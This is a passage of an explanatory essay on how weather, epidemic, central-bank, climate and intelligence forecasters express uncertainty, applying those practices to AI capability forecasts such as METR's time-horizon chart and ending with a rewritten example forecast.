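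### The hurricane cone

The National Hurricane Center's cone shows where the centre of a storm will probably go over the next five days. Forecasters draw a circle around each forecast position and then draw an outline around all the circles. Each circle's radius is the distance within which two-thirds of the center's errors fell over the previous five years. The National Hurricane Center's *Products and Services Update for 2026 Hurricane Season* gives these radii for the Atlantic:

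| Hours ahead | Radius in 2026 (nautical miles) | Radius in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 39 | 39 |
| 48 | 62 | 67 |
| 72 | 95 | 100 |
| 96 | 134 | 142 |
| 120 | 200 | 213 |

The radius at five days is about five times the radius at one day. If errors grew with the square root of the horizon, as they do at first in a random walk, the five-day radius would be only 87 nautical miles. The center has past errors for every horizon, so it doesn't need a theory of how fast to widen the range.

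When the cone first appeared in 2002, the center sized its circles by the average error over ten years. Since 2007 it has used the two-thirds rule and five years of errors. The shorter period excludes older errors, which are generally larger. The drawback is that every Atlantic storm in a season gets circles of the same size, even if the models' forecasts are close together for one storm and far apart for another.

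In 2026 the center began testing a cone made of ellipses, which treats errors in a storm's forecast speed separately from errors to the left or right of its forecast track. Each ellipse should contain the storm's center 90% of the time, so its two widths have to be chosen together. If each width covered 90% of the errors in its own direction, and the errors were independent and normally distributed, the ellipse would contain the storm's center only about 74% of the time.

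After each season the center publishes a verification report. It measures skill against a simple model that knows how storms usually move and how this one is moving now, but nothing else about the current atmosphere:

$$\text{skill} = 100 \times \frac{e_b - e_f}{e_b}$$

Here *e_b* is the simple model's error and *e_f* is the official forecast's. The *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season*, by Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues (2026), gives an average Atlantic track error of 53.4 nautical miles at 48 hours and a skill of 72%, so the simple model's average error must have been about 190 nautical miles. The official error at 48 hours was 196 nautical miles in 1989, according to the National Hurricane Center's *Average NHC Atlantic Track Forecast Errors*.

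The baseline helps show whether large errors come from poor forecasting or from a year that was hard to forecast. Errors in forecasting the strength of Atlantic storms were up to 50% larger in 2025 than the five-year average, but the simple model's errors rose by up to 90%. Cangialosi and colleagues conclude from this that skill stayed near its record high. They also report that the center missed its official accuracy targets for both track and strength, and that storms formed more often than its low seven-day probabilities implied.

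### Epidemics

The US COVID-19 Forecast Hub, which researchers at the University of Massachusetts Amherst ran with the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, collected forecasts from dozens of teams every week starting in April 2020. Most were for one to four weeks ahead. For deaths, each team submitted 23 quantiles, from 1% to 99%. The Hub combined them into an ensemble, at first by averaging each quantile across teams and later by taking the median, so that one extreme forecast had little influence.

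In the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Cramer, Ray and colleagues (2022) evaluated the death forecasts. They used a weighted average of interval scores and compared each team with a baseline forecast that next week would look like this one. The ensemble's forecasts were the most consistently accurate. The few teams that forecast much further ahead had errors three to five times as large at 20 weeks as at one week.

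COVID-19 cases were harder to forecast than deaths. Deaths follow infections by several weeks, so forecasters could use recent case counts to predict deaths, but they had no equally good early sign of new cases. Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Challenges of COVID-19 Case Forecasting in the US, 2020–2021*, examined about 9.7 million forecasts from 24 teams. Coverage for cases fell as the horizon grew. It fell furthest while cases were climbing in the winter 2020, Delta and Omicron waves, when coverage of the 95% ranges dropped below 50%.

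In September 2021 the Hub stopped issuing ensemble forecasts of cases more than one week ahead and of hospital admissions more than two weeks ahead, but it kept the four-week forecasts of deaths. It based these limits on the past performance of its forecasts for each quantity. For longer periods, a separate Scenario Modeling Hub published projections that assumed particular vaccination rates or new variants.

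The 9.7 million forecasts contain much less information than the same number of independent forecasts would. A new variant affected every state and nearly every team at about the same time, so the forecasts tested the models on only a few waves. The AI Digest's survey for 2025 had the same problem on a smaller scale.

### Central banks

Four times a year, the Bank of England forecasts the economy over the next three years. Changes in interest rates take a long time to affect prices and jobs, so the officials who set rates need forecasts that look far ahead, even if those forecasts are poor. This gives a central bank less choice of horizon than a hurricane forecaster, who can stop at five days.

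In the 1990s the Bank of England began publishing its forecasts as fan charts, in which shaded bands spread out from recent data to show the probability of different outcomes. According to Bernanke (2024), in *Forecasting for monetary policy making and communication at the Bank of England*, the Bank initially based the fan's width on its forecast errors since 2004, with less weight on those from 2020. The Monetary Policy Committee, which sets interest rates, could then widen or narrow the fan and tilt it up or down.

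The statistical shape behind the fan joins two halves of normal distributions at the most likely value. If the standard deviation is *σ*₁ for the lower half and *σ*₂ for the upper half, then

$$\text{mean} = \text{mode} + \sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,(\sigma_2 - \sigma_1)$$

and the chance of an outcome above the mode is *σ*₂/(*σ*₁ + *σ*₂). Suppose the most likely inflation rate is 2%, with standard deviations of 1 point below and 1.5 points above. The mean is then 2.4%, and there is a 60% chance that inflation will be above 2%. A committee that changes the 1.5 to 2 by judgement raises the mean to 2.8% without changing its central forecast.

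Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, watched the committee at work and interviewed its members. He found that its adjustments had little or no explicit basis in data and gave a false sense of precision. The fan charts for inflation, growth and unemployment were also inconsistent with one another, because reconciling them would have taken hundreds of simulations. Journalists and investors mostly ignored the charts. He recommended scrapping them and publishing the Bank's record of past errors, an analysis of recent ones and alternative scenarios.

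Bernanke objected mainly to unexplained judgement in a forecast that looked like a calculation. He called using past errors a defensible first step, but noted that they don't account for changes in the economy or in the forecasting process. AI forecasters also adjust their models by hand. But when Eli Lifland did so for the Automated Coder, he published both the model's date and his own, so readers can see how much of the forecast is judgement.

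The Bank of England (2024) committed to acting on all 12 of the review's recommendations. It has since given scenarios a larger role. In May 2025, for instance, it published two scenarios alongside its main projection, one with weaker demand and one with more persistent inflation.

The review also compared the Bank's accuracy with that of six other central banks. All had become much less accurate in the previous few years because the pandemic, the jump in energy prices and supply problems affected them all. A bank that added the other banks' errors to its own short record would therefore gain fewer independent cases than it seemed to.

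### Climate

Climate scientists make projections to 2100 and beyond, although nobody can forecast the weather a month from now. *Tackling Climate Change with Machine Learning* (2019) explains that slow, predictable changes in the ocean, land and ice drive long-term climate trends. The largest unknown is often what people will do. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, therefore gives a separate range for each path of emissions. These are the figures from its 2021 report on the physical science:

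| Emissions | Warming by 2081–2100, compared with 1850–1900 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 1.8°C | 1.3–2.4°C |
| Intermediate | 2.7°C | 2.1–3.5°C |
| Very high | 4.4°C | 3.3–5.7°C |

The IPCC doesn't assign probabilities to the emissions paths, so the table contains no overall forecast of warming. The ranges for low and very high emissions don't overlap, so a single range for all three paths would hide how much warming depends on policy.

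Conditional projections can still be tested. *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (Hausfather et al., 2020) examined 17 projections published between 1970 and 2007. Ten matched the warming that followed, and 14 did after the researchers adjusted for differences between the assumed and actual emissions and other influences on the climate. This method separates errors about the climate from errors about human behaviour. A forecast that links AI progress to training compute could be tested in the same way, by putting in the compute that companies actually used.

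The IPCC also uses two scales for uncertainty, which Mastrandrea and colleagues (2010) set out in a guidance note for its authors. The likelihood scale expresses the probability of an outcome. "Likely" means 66–100%, "very likely" 90–100% and "virtually certain" 99–100%, with matching terms for improbable outcomes. The confidence scale rates the basis for a statement from "very low" to "very high", in five levels, according to the quality of the evidence and how far it agrees.

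Both scales are useful in sea-level projections. For very high emissions, the 2021 report gives a likely rise of 0.63 to 1.01 metres by 2100. It adds that a rise approaching 2 metres can't be ruled out, but assigns low confidence to the ice-sheet processes that would cause it. Readers could not tell from a wider range alone that scientists understand one part of it much less well than the rest.

Authors choose confidence levels by their own judgment, so two groups could reasonably choose different ones. "Medium confidence" can't be scored against an outcome the way a probability can. Confidence levels are mainly useful for seeing which statements new evidence is most likely to change.

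### Intelligence

In 1951 a US intelligence estimate called a Soviet-backed attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who helped to write it, meant odds of about 65 to 35 in favour. When he asked the colleagues who had agreed on the phrase, their answers ranged from 20% to 80%. Kent described this in *Words of Estimative Probability* (1964) and proposed a fixed meaning for each term of this kind. Many of his colleagues resisted, but the US and British governments now have official scales for such terms.

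| Kent's proposal, 1964 | US Intelligence Community Directive 203, 2015 | UK probability yardstick |
|---|---|---|
| almost certainly not: 2–12% | almost no chance: 1–5% | remote chance: up to 5% |
| – | very unlikely: 5–20% | highly unlikely: 10–20% |
| probably not: 20–40% | unlikely: 20–45% | unlikely: 25–35% |
| chances about even: 40–60% | roughly even chance: 45–55% | realistic possibility: 40–50% |
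| probable: 63–87% | likely: 55–80% | likely: 55–75% |
| – | very likely: 80–95% | highly likely: 80–90% |
| almost certain: 87–99% | almost certain: 95–99% | almost certain: 95% or more |

The British scale leaves gaps between its terms, so an analyst who believes the chance is 37% has to choose a neighbouring band. The American scale has no such gaps. Both define "likely" differently from the IPCC, which sets no upper limit below 100%, and the Weather Service, which uses it for 60–70%. When Lifland and colleagues wrote in November that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, they could have meant anything from 55% to nearly 100%, depending on the scale.

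Directive 203 also separates likelihood from confidence, and tells analysts not to put both in the same sentence, because a statement like "We have high confidence that an attack is unlikely" is easy to misread. Analysts should say how likely the attack is, then explain in another sentence how good their sources are.

Intelligence analysts have no standard forecast horizon. They answer questions about a particular election or weapons programme, and for the distant future they often use scenarios, as the US National Intelligence Council did in its 2021 report on the world in 2040. Agencies rarely publish their accuracy, but *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (Mandel and Barnes, 2014) scored 1,514 forecasts by Canadian analysts. The analysts were good at distinguishing what would happen from what wouldn't, but they were underconfident, giving probabilities too close to 50%.

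### Which practices need a long record?

| Field | Past cases | Stability of the system | Known causal laws | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weather | thousands of forecasts a year | high | strong | days |
| Epidemics | many weekly results, few separate waves | variants and behaviour change within months | partial | weeks |
| Central banks | four forecasts a year | large shocks change it | weak and disputed | months to three years |
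| Climate | one planet, with slow trends | physics is stable, policy isn't | strong for warming, weaker for ice sheets | decades |
| Intelligence | many judgements, few alike | opponents can react | very weak | months to years, if ever |
| AI capability | a few years of test scores, few dated milestones | methods, tests and spending change within a year or two | regularities, but no law that links compute to useful work | months for scores, years for milestones |

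AI forecasting has faster feedback than climate science, but it lacks the physics that lets climate scientists look decades ahead. It is perhaps most like forecasting in central banking, where there are also few past cases and the system changes as people study it. Benchmark forecasts for the next few months are more like epidemic forecasts.

A simple calculation shows how many cases a method like the hurricane cone would need. Suppose a forecaster has *n* past errors, and the next error comes from the same process and is equally likely to have any rank among them. The probability that it is smaller than the largest past error is

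$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

With five past errors, a range that extends by the largest error on each side of the forecast has only an 83% chance of containing the next outcome. A 90% range needs at least nine errors, and a 95% range needs 19. For one-year forecasts made once a year, that means nine or 19 years of results from an unchanged process. Making the one-year forecast every month would add fewer independent errors than forecasts, because consecutive forecasts would share most of the same surprises. Nine three-month forecasts made one after another would take a little over two years.

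Checking calibration takes dozens of independent outcomes, and so does adjusting an ensemble until its spread matches its errors. Other technologies can supply some of the cases AI lacks, as in Farmer and Lafond's backtests, but only if AI progress behaves like progress in those technologies. AI forecasters can already run thousands of simulations, but these can't show whether the input ranges were too narrow.

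Other practices need no record. A forecaster can define an event as precisely as the Weather Service defines rain, publish a numerical scale for words such as "likely", and state confidence separately. For example, a forecaster might give a 70% chance that the best measured task time horizon will double within six months, then add that confidence is low because most of the evidence comes from a single organisation's tests. Readers can score the 70% later, and they can see from the stated confidence that one revision of the tests could change it a lot.

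The Forecast Hub's common format and the Hurricane Center's comparison with a simple baseline would also have worked from the first week. For AI, the baseline could be the existing trend, extended by a formula that the forecaster publishes in advance. A verification report needs only one finished round of forecasts. AI Futures Project's grading of *AI 2027* is already close to such a report, although the overall grade depends on how the project weights the predictions. The Hurricane Center also grades itself, but it uses the same formula every year and publishes the individual errors, so anyone can repeat the calculation.

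## How do readers understand forecast ranges?

A published scale of probability words helps only if readers apply it. In experiments on climate reports, most readers did not, even when they had the scale in front of them. Numbers work better, although people can misread ranges and charts too. None of the experiments below used AI forecasts, so applying their results to AI takes some judgement.

### Words with and without numbers

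Budescu, Broomell and Por (2009), in *Improving Communication of Uncertainty in the Reports of the Intergovernmental Panel*, gave 223 volunteers at the University of Illinois 13 sentences from the IPCC's 2007 climate report. The volunteers estimated the probability each sentence was meant to convey. One group saw only the sentences with their probability words, and another could also open the IPCC's table of meanings at any time. Two other groups saw a numerical range beside each probability word.

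| Term | IPCC meaning | Median reading, no numbers in the text | Median reading, numbers in the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| very likely | over 90% | 86% | 90% |
| likely | over 66% | 67% | 70% |
| unlikely | under 33% | 33% | 24% |
| very unlikely | under 10% | 33% | 17% |

The typical reader saw no difference between "unlikely" and "very unlikely" when the text gave no numbers. A quarter of the volunteers took "very likely" to mean less than 70%. Putting numbers in the text cut the share of interpretations outside the IPCC's ranges from 53% to 41%. Being able to open the table helped only slightly.

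A later study of more than 11,000 people in 24 countries found the same pattern. Most of them read "very likely" as around 70%, according to Fordham University, where Budescu works. Adding numbers to the terms doubled the share of correct readings for the most extreme ones. FERN's *Climate change report undercut by cloudy language* reports that the overall share of correct readings rose from 27% to 40%.

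Another approach is to define the words as readers already use them. Emily Ho, David Budescu and colleagues (2015), in *Improving the communication of uncertainty in climate science and intelligence analysis*, derived definitions from the responses of about 340 Americans and tested them on people in Britain and Australia. In one version, "likely" meant 45–65% and "very likely" meant anything above that. The new definitions matched 41–50% of readers' interpretations, compared with 25–27% for the IPCC's. Some of this gain is automatic, because a band from 65% to 100% includes more answers than one from 90% to 100%. With such a wide band, readers also can't tell whether the writer means 70% or 95%.

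Because the range for "likely" is low, many readers may have taken the "likely" in Lifland and colleagues' November forecast for 2027 to mean little more than an even chance.

### Does a range cost trust?

Some experts leave out uncertainty for fear of looking incompetent. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) reports five experiments with 5,780 people and finds little reason for this fear if the uncertainty is given as a numerical range. In the first experiment, 1,122 people read a figure such as the number of unemployed people in Britain. Some also read a minimum and a maximum, while others read that the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower". On a seven-point scale, average trust in the figure was 4.5 with no mention of uncertainty, 4.3 with the range and 3.5 with the verbal statement.

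Across the four online experiments, ranges lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations and verbal statements by 0.55. Ranges had almost no effect on trust in the source. The fifth experiment took place in a live BBC News article, where 1,531 readers saw the unemployment rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as 3.9% with a range of 3.7% to 4.1%. The range made the figure seem slightly less certain but did not measurably lower trust in it or in the statisticians. The word "estimated" had no clear effect.

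Most of these ranges are narrow by the standards of AI forecasting, but the third experiment included a fall in unemployment of 116,000 with a range of 17,000 to 215,000. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, a ratio similar to that of METR's range of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. Trust in the number did not fall significantly when people saw the estimate and the range together, but it did when they saw the range alone or written as "±99,000".

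In the second experiment, halving or doubling the width of the range did not significantly change how uncertain the number seemed to participants, perhaps because they had nothing to compare the range with. The width is often the main message of an AI forecast, so a forecaster may need to explain it, for example by saying that "the true figure could be less than half the estimate or more than five times as high." The experiments also concerned present facts, and people may react differently to uncertainty about the future.

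### What people see inside a range

Readers have to guess how the probability is spread within a range. Van der Bles and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs about climate change or US gun laws affected how they thought the probability was spread within an ambiguous range. Someone who already expects rapid AI progress might likewise focus mostly on the top end.

Treating every value in a range as equally likely would also be a mistake, especially when the range is lopsided. A reader who did this with METR's range for Opus 4.6 would expect about 36 hours, three times METR's estimate, and would see an 89% chance that the true figure is above 12 hours. Treating every doubling as equally likely would give a middle value of about 19 hours. Publishing a central estimate and a few quantiles with the range leaves readers much less to guess.

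Readers also misread charts. *Exploring the Impact of Visualization Design on Non-Expert Interpretation* (Millet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2022) lists several ways in which people misread the hurricane cone. Some feel safe just outside the cone, although the storm's centre has about a one-in-three chance of leaving it. Others take the widening cone to mean that the storm will grow.

Padilla, Ruginski and Creem-Regehr (2017), in *Effects of ensemble and summary displays on interpretations of geospatial uncertainty data*, studied the second mistake by having 182 students judge the size or strength of a storm when it reached an oil rig, using either a cone or a set of possible tracks. The cone's width misled people about the storm's size. The tracks gave a better sense of the probabilities, but people could give too much weight to a single track when judging one location.

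Millet and colleagues tried to improve the cone by blurring its edge, adding graded shading and explaining how to read it. Forty-three students then estimated the paths of nine storms, and they did no better with the new designs than with the official one. A study this small could have missed a modest improvement. A shaded band around an AI trend often has a hard edge and widens with time, as the cone does. Readers could mistake its upper edge for a limit on progress, or its widening for acceleration.

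### METR's chart in the press

METR's 2025 paper predicted that AI would be able to automate many month-long software tasks within five years if the paper's results carried over to real software work. Second Thoughts complained at the time that people widely took this to mean that artificial general intelligence would arrive within five years. These readers had dropped the condition and extended a result about software to work in general.

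METR's tasks also scored low on its 16-point messiness scale. The longer ones averaged 3.2 and none scored above 8, whereas writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Thomas Kwa gives a more extreme example of how abilities differ in his January 2026 note for METR. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of only about two minutes for making coffee in the real world.

By 2026, people on Wall Street were following the chart. The Indian Express described people searching it for signs that the AI boom was fading or accelerating, or for confirmation of what they already believed. Witkin describes screenshots of it spreading on social media, often with the suggestion that AI would soon replace many knowledge workers.

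Screenshots tend to leave out the numerical intervals. Lee found the interval for Opus 4.6 by hovering over the model's dot on METR's website. In April 2026, critics writing online called the chart misleading because its top edge cut off the upper end of that interval. They also noted that the intervals overlapped for models of obviously different ability, such as GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

A METR staff member agreed that the intervals were large but said they mostly reflect uncertainty about the tasks, so differences between models are generally significant. He said the real fix was probably to present the uncertainty better. Nguyen and Fithian recommend reading time horizons together with diagnostic plots that help show whether the figures measure what they are supposed to.

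Reports also leave out the success rate. In November, Newsroom America described METR's original plot as showing that the length of tasks the best models "could successfully complete" doubled every four months. Without the 50% success rate, this sounds as if the models complete those tasks reliably. The four-month figure was also a later estimate; METR's 2025 paper gave seven months. The same article reports that AI might be speeding up progress at Anthropic by a factor of two, but omits METR's plausible range of 1.3 to 3.

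How much a 50% failure rate matters depends on the use. The discussion on Marcus's blog contrasts a researcher, who can check every result and discard the failures, with a company that sends a model's output straight to customers and may need 95% to 99.9% reliability. Kwa adds that doubling the time horizon doesn't double the amount of work AI can automate. A model might need help half as often, but each failure could be more complicated and take a person longer to fix.

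METR's staff have tried to correct these readings. Derek Thompson quotes one of them, Sydney Von Arx, as saying that people are "reading too much into the graph" in several ways. MIT Technology Review blamed the complexity of the measures, according to Newsroom America. Complexity is probably part of the reason, but a single sentence could state both the success rate and the interval.

### Numbers and false precision

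Many organisations prefer to express probabilities in words because an exact number can suggest more knowledge than anyone has. *Verbal probabilities*, a study of how people interpret such words, mentions this preference among intelligence agencies and doctors, and the concern that numbers give an "illusion of rigor". Emily Ho and colleagues point to a less admirable motive in the law, where numbers could make people more accountable and expose their mistakes.

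The worry about precision has some experimental support. In the 2009 study, one group saw the IPCC's full ranges beside the words, while another saw ranges of only 5 or 10 percentage points. Both groups were then asked for the lowest and highest values the authors could have meant by "very likely". The answers spanned about 23 points in the group that saw the full ranges and about 11 in the group that saw the narrower ones. Readers accepted the precision they were given, and presumably would have done so even if the evidence didn't justify it.

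Vague words don't solve this problem, because readers still put a number on them and their numbers vary widely. Issues in Science and Technology's *Communicating Uncertainty* argues that when experts don't say how strong the evidence is, decision-makers have to guess and may end up with too much or too little confidence. The European Food Safety Authority's *Guidance on Communication of Uncertainty in Scientific Assessments* finds that researchers agree in criticising the use of probability words alone.

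Giving a less precise number is the better way to avoid false precision. Budescu and colleagues recommend making a statement as precise as the evidence allows. A forecaster who can't defend 52% can say 35–65%, as Lifland and colleagues did for white-collar work, and should also say how much of the range comes from judgement.

### RAND's advice to planners

The summary of the RAND policy review by Sarma and colleagues puts the central estimates of prediction markets and computing-based models in the 2030s and the survey median at 2047, without a range for either. The review later rates predictions of specific years as low in "robustness" and trends in computing power and investment as high, and it advises decision-makers to treat those predictions as tentative. These ratings describe how consistent and independent the evidence is, not how accurately it predicts a date. Language models drafted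 most of the text, which the researchers directed, checked and revised.

If officials prepare for a range of possible futures, as the review advises, the right time to act depends on the policy. Security measures should respond to what AI systems have been shown to do, even before companies release them. Help for displaced workers can follow observed changes in jobs and wages, although governments need years to build the programmes. Support for research should continue regardless of the forecasts.

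Sarma and colleagues also want explicit triggers for reassessment, such as AI completing multi-week software projects by itself or automating more than half of AI research. Either would require planners to revisit assumptions that depend on slow progress. Sarma and colleagues warn against "trip wires" that set off a response automatically, because people often dispute what a threshold means when AI reaches it, and the right response depends on circumstances nobody can fully anticipate.

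It is hard to tell whether AI has met their first trigger. In April 2026 Epoch AI reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had reimplemented a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit by itself, which it believed would take a human engineer weeks. But in November METR still estimated that the best models had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a human only about one work week. The answer depends on how many projects count, how often AI must succeed and who decides, so a trigger needs to specify these details just as a forecast does.

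### A claim rewritten

Suppose someone says, "AI will be doing month-long tasks by the end of 2027." A fuller version could read:

> As of 5 December 2026, it is likely (about 65%) that by 31 December 2027 METR will have published a 50% task time horizon of at least one work-month (167 hours) for a publicly available model. A model at that level would still fail about half of tasks that long. The median date for reaching this level is August 2027, with an 80% range from March 2027 to December 2028. The forecast horizon is 13 months for the 65% probability and about two years for the end of the range. The forecast starts from about 40 hours for the best public models in METR's November 2026 update. It assumes no deliberate slowdown, a doubling time of 3.6 to 7 months and no major change to METR's tasks. It applies to self-contained tasks, mostly in software and AI research. Confidence is low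 because the evidence comes mainly from one organisation. The next review is on 1 June 2027, or earlier if METR changes its tasks.

Going from 40 to 167 hours takes 2.1 doublings. At METR's 4.3-month doubling time, those would take nine months from the November update, which gives August 2027. If today's true figure is 80 hours and the doubling time is 3.6 months, the date is March 2027. If the true figure is 20 hours and the doubling time is seven months, the date is September 2028, to which the example adds three months for delays in testing. Calling this an 80% range is a judgement, as is the 65%.

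The forecaster can check the forecast early, at the 1 June review. By then, the best time horizon should be about 110 hours on the central trend and 75 hours on the slow one. A result well below 75 hours, after allowing for measurement error, would be a reason to move the forecast dates later.

| Addition | Support |
|---|---|
| "About 65%" beside "likely" | Strong: numbers beside words improved understanding in Budescu and colleagues' experiment and in the 24-country study |
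| A median with the range | Moderate: trust held up when van der Bles and colleagues gave an estimate and a range, but fell with a range alone |
| An exact target | Weak: readers gave "likely" higher values for a vague event than for a precise one, but the two sentences also differed in other ways |
| The 50% success rate and the failures it implies | Judgement, based on how people have misread METR's chart |
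| The kind of task | Judgement; most month-long human projects require collaboration, which METR's tasks don't test |
| Starting models, assumptions and forecast horizon | Judgement; people need them to check or update the forecast |
| A separate statement of confidence | Judgement, borrowed from climate science and intelligence |
| A review date | Judgement, in line with Sarma and colleagues' advice on reassessment |

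Most journalists won't print all of this, so the first two sentences contain the probability, the deadline, the deciding rule and the failure rate. Someone who quotes only those sentences will still state the forecast correctly.
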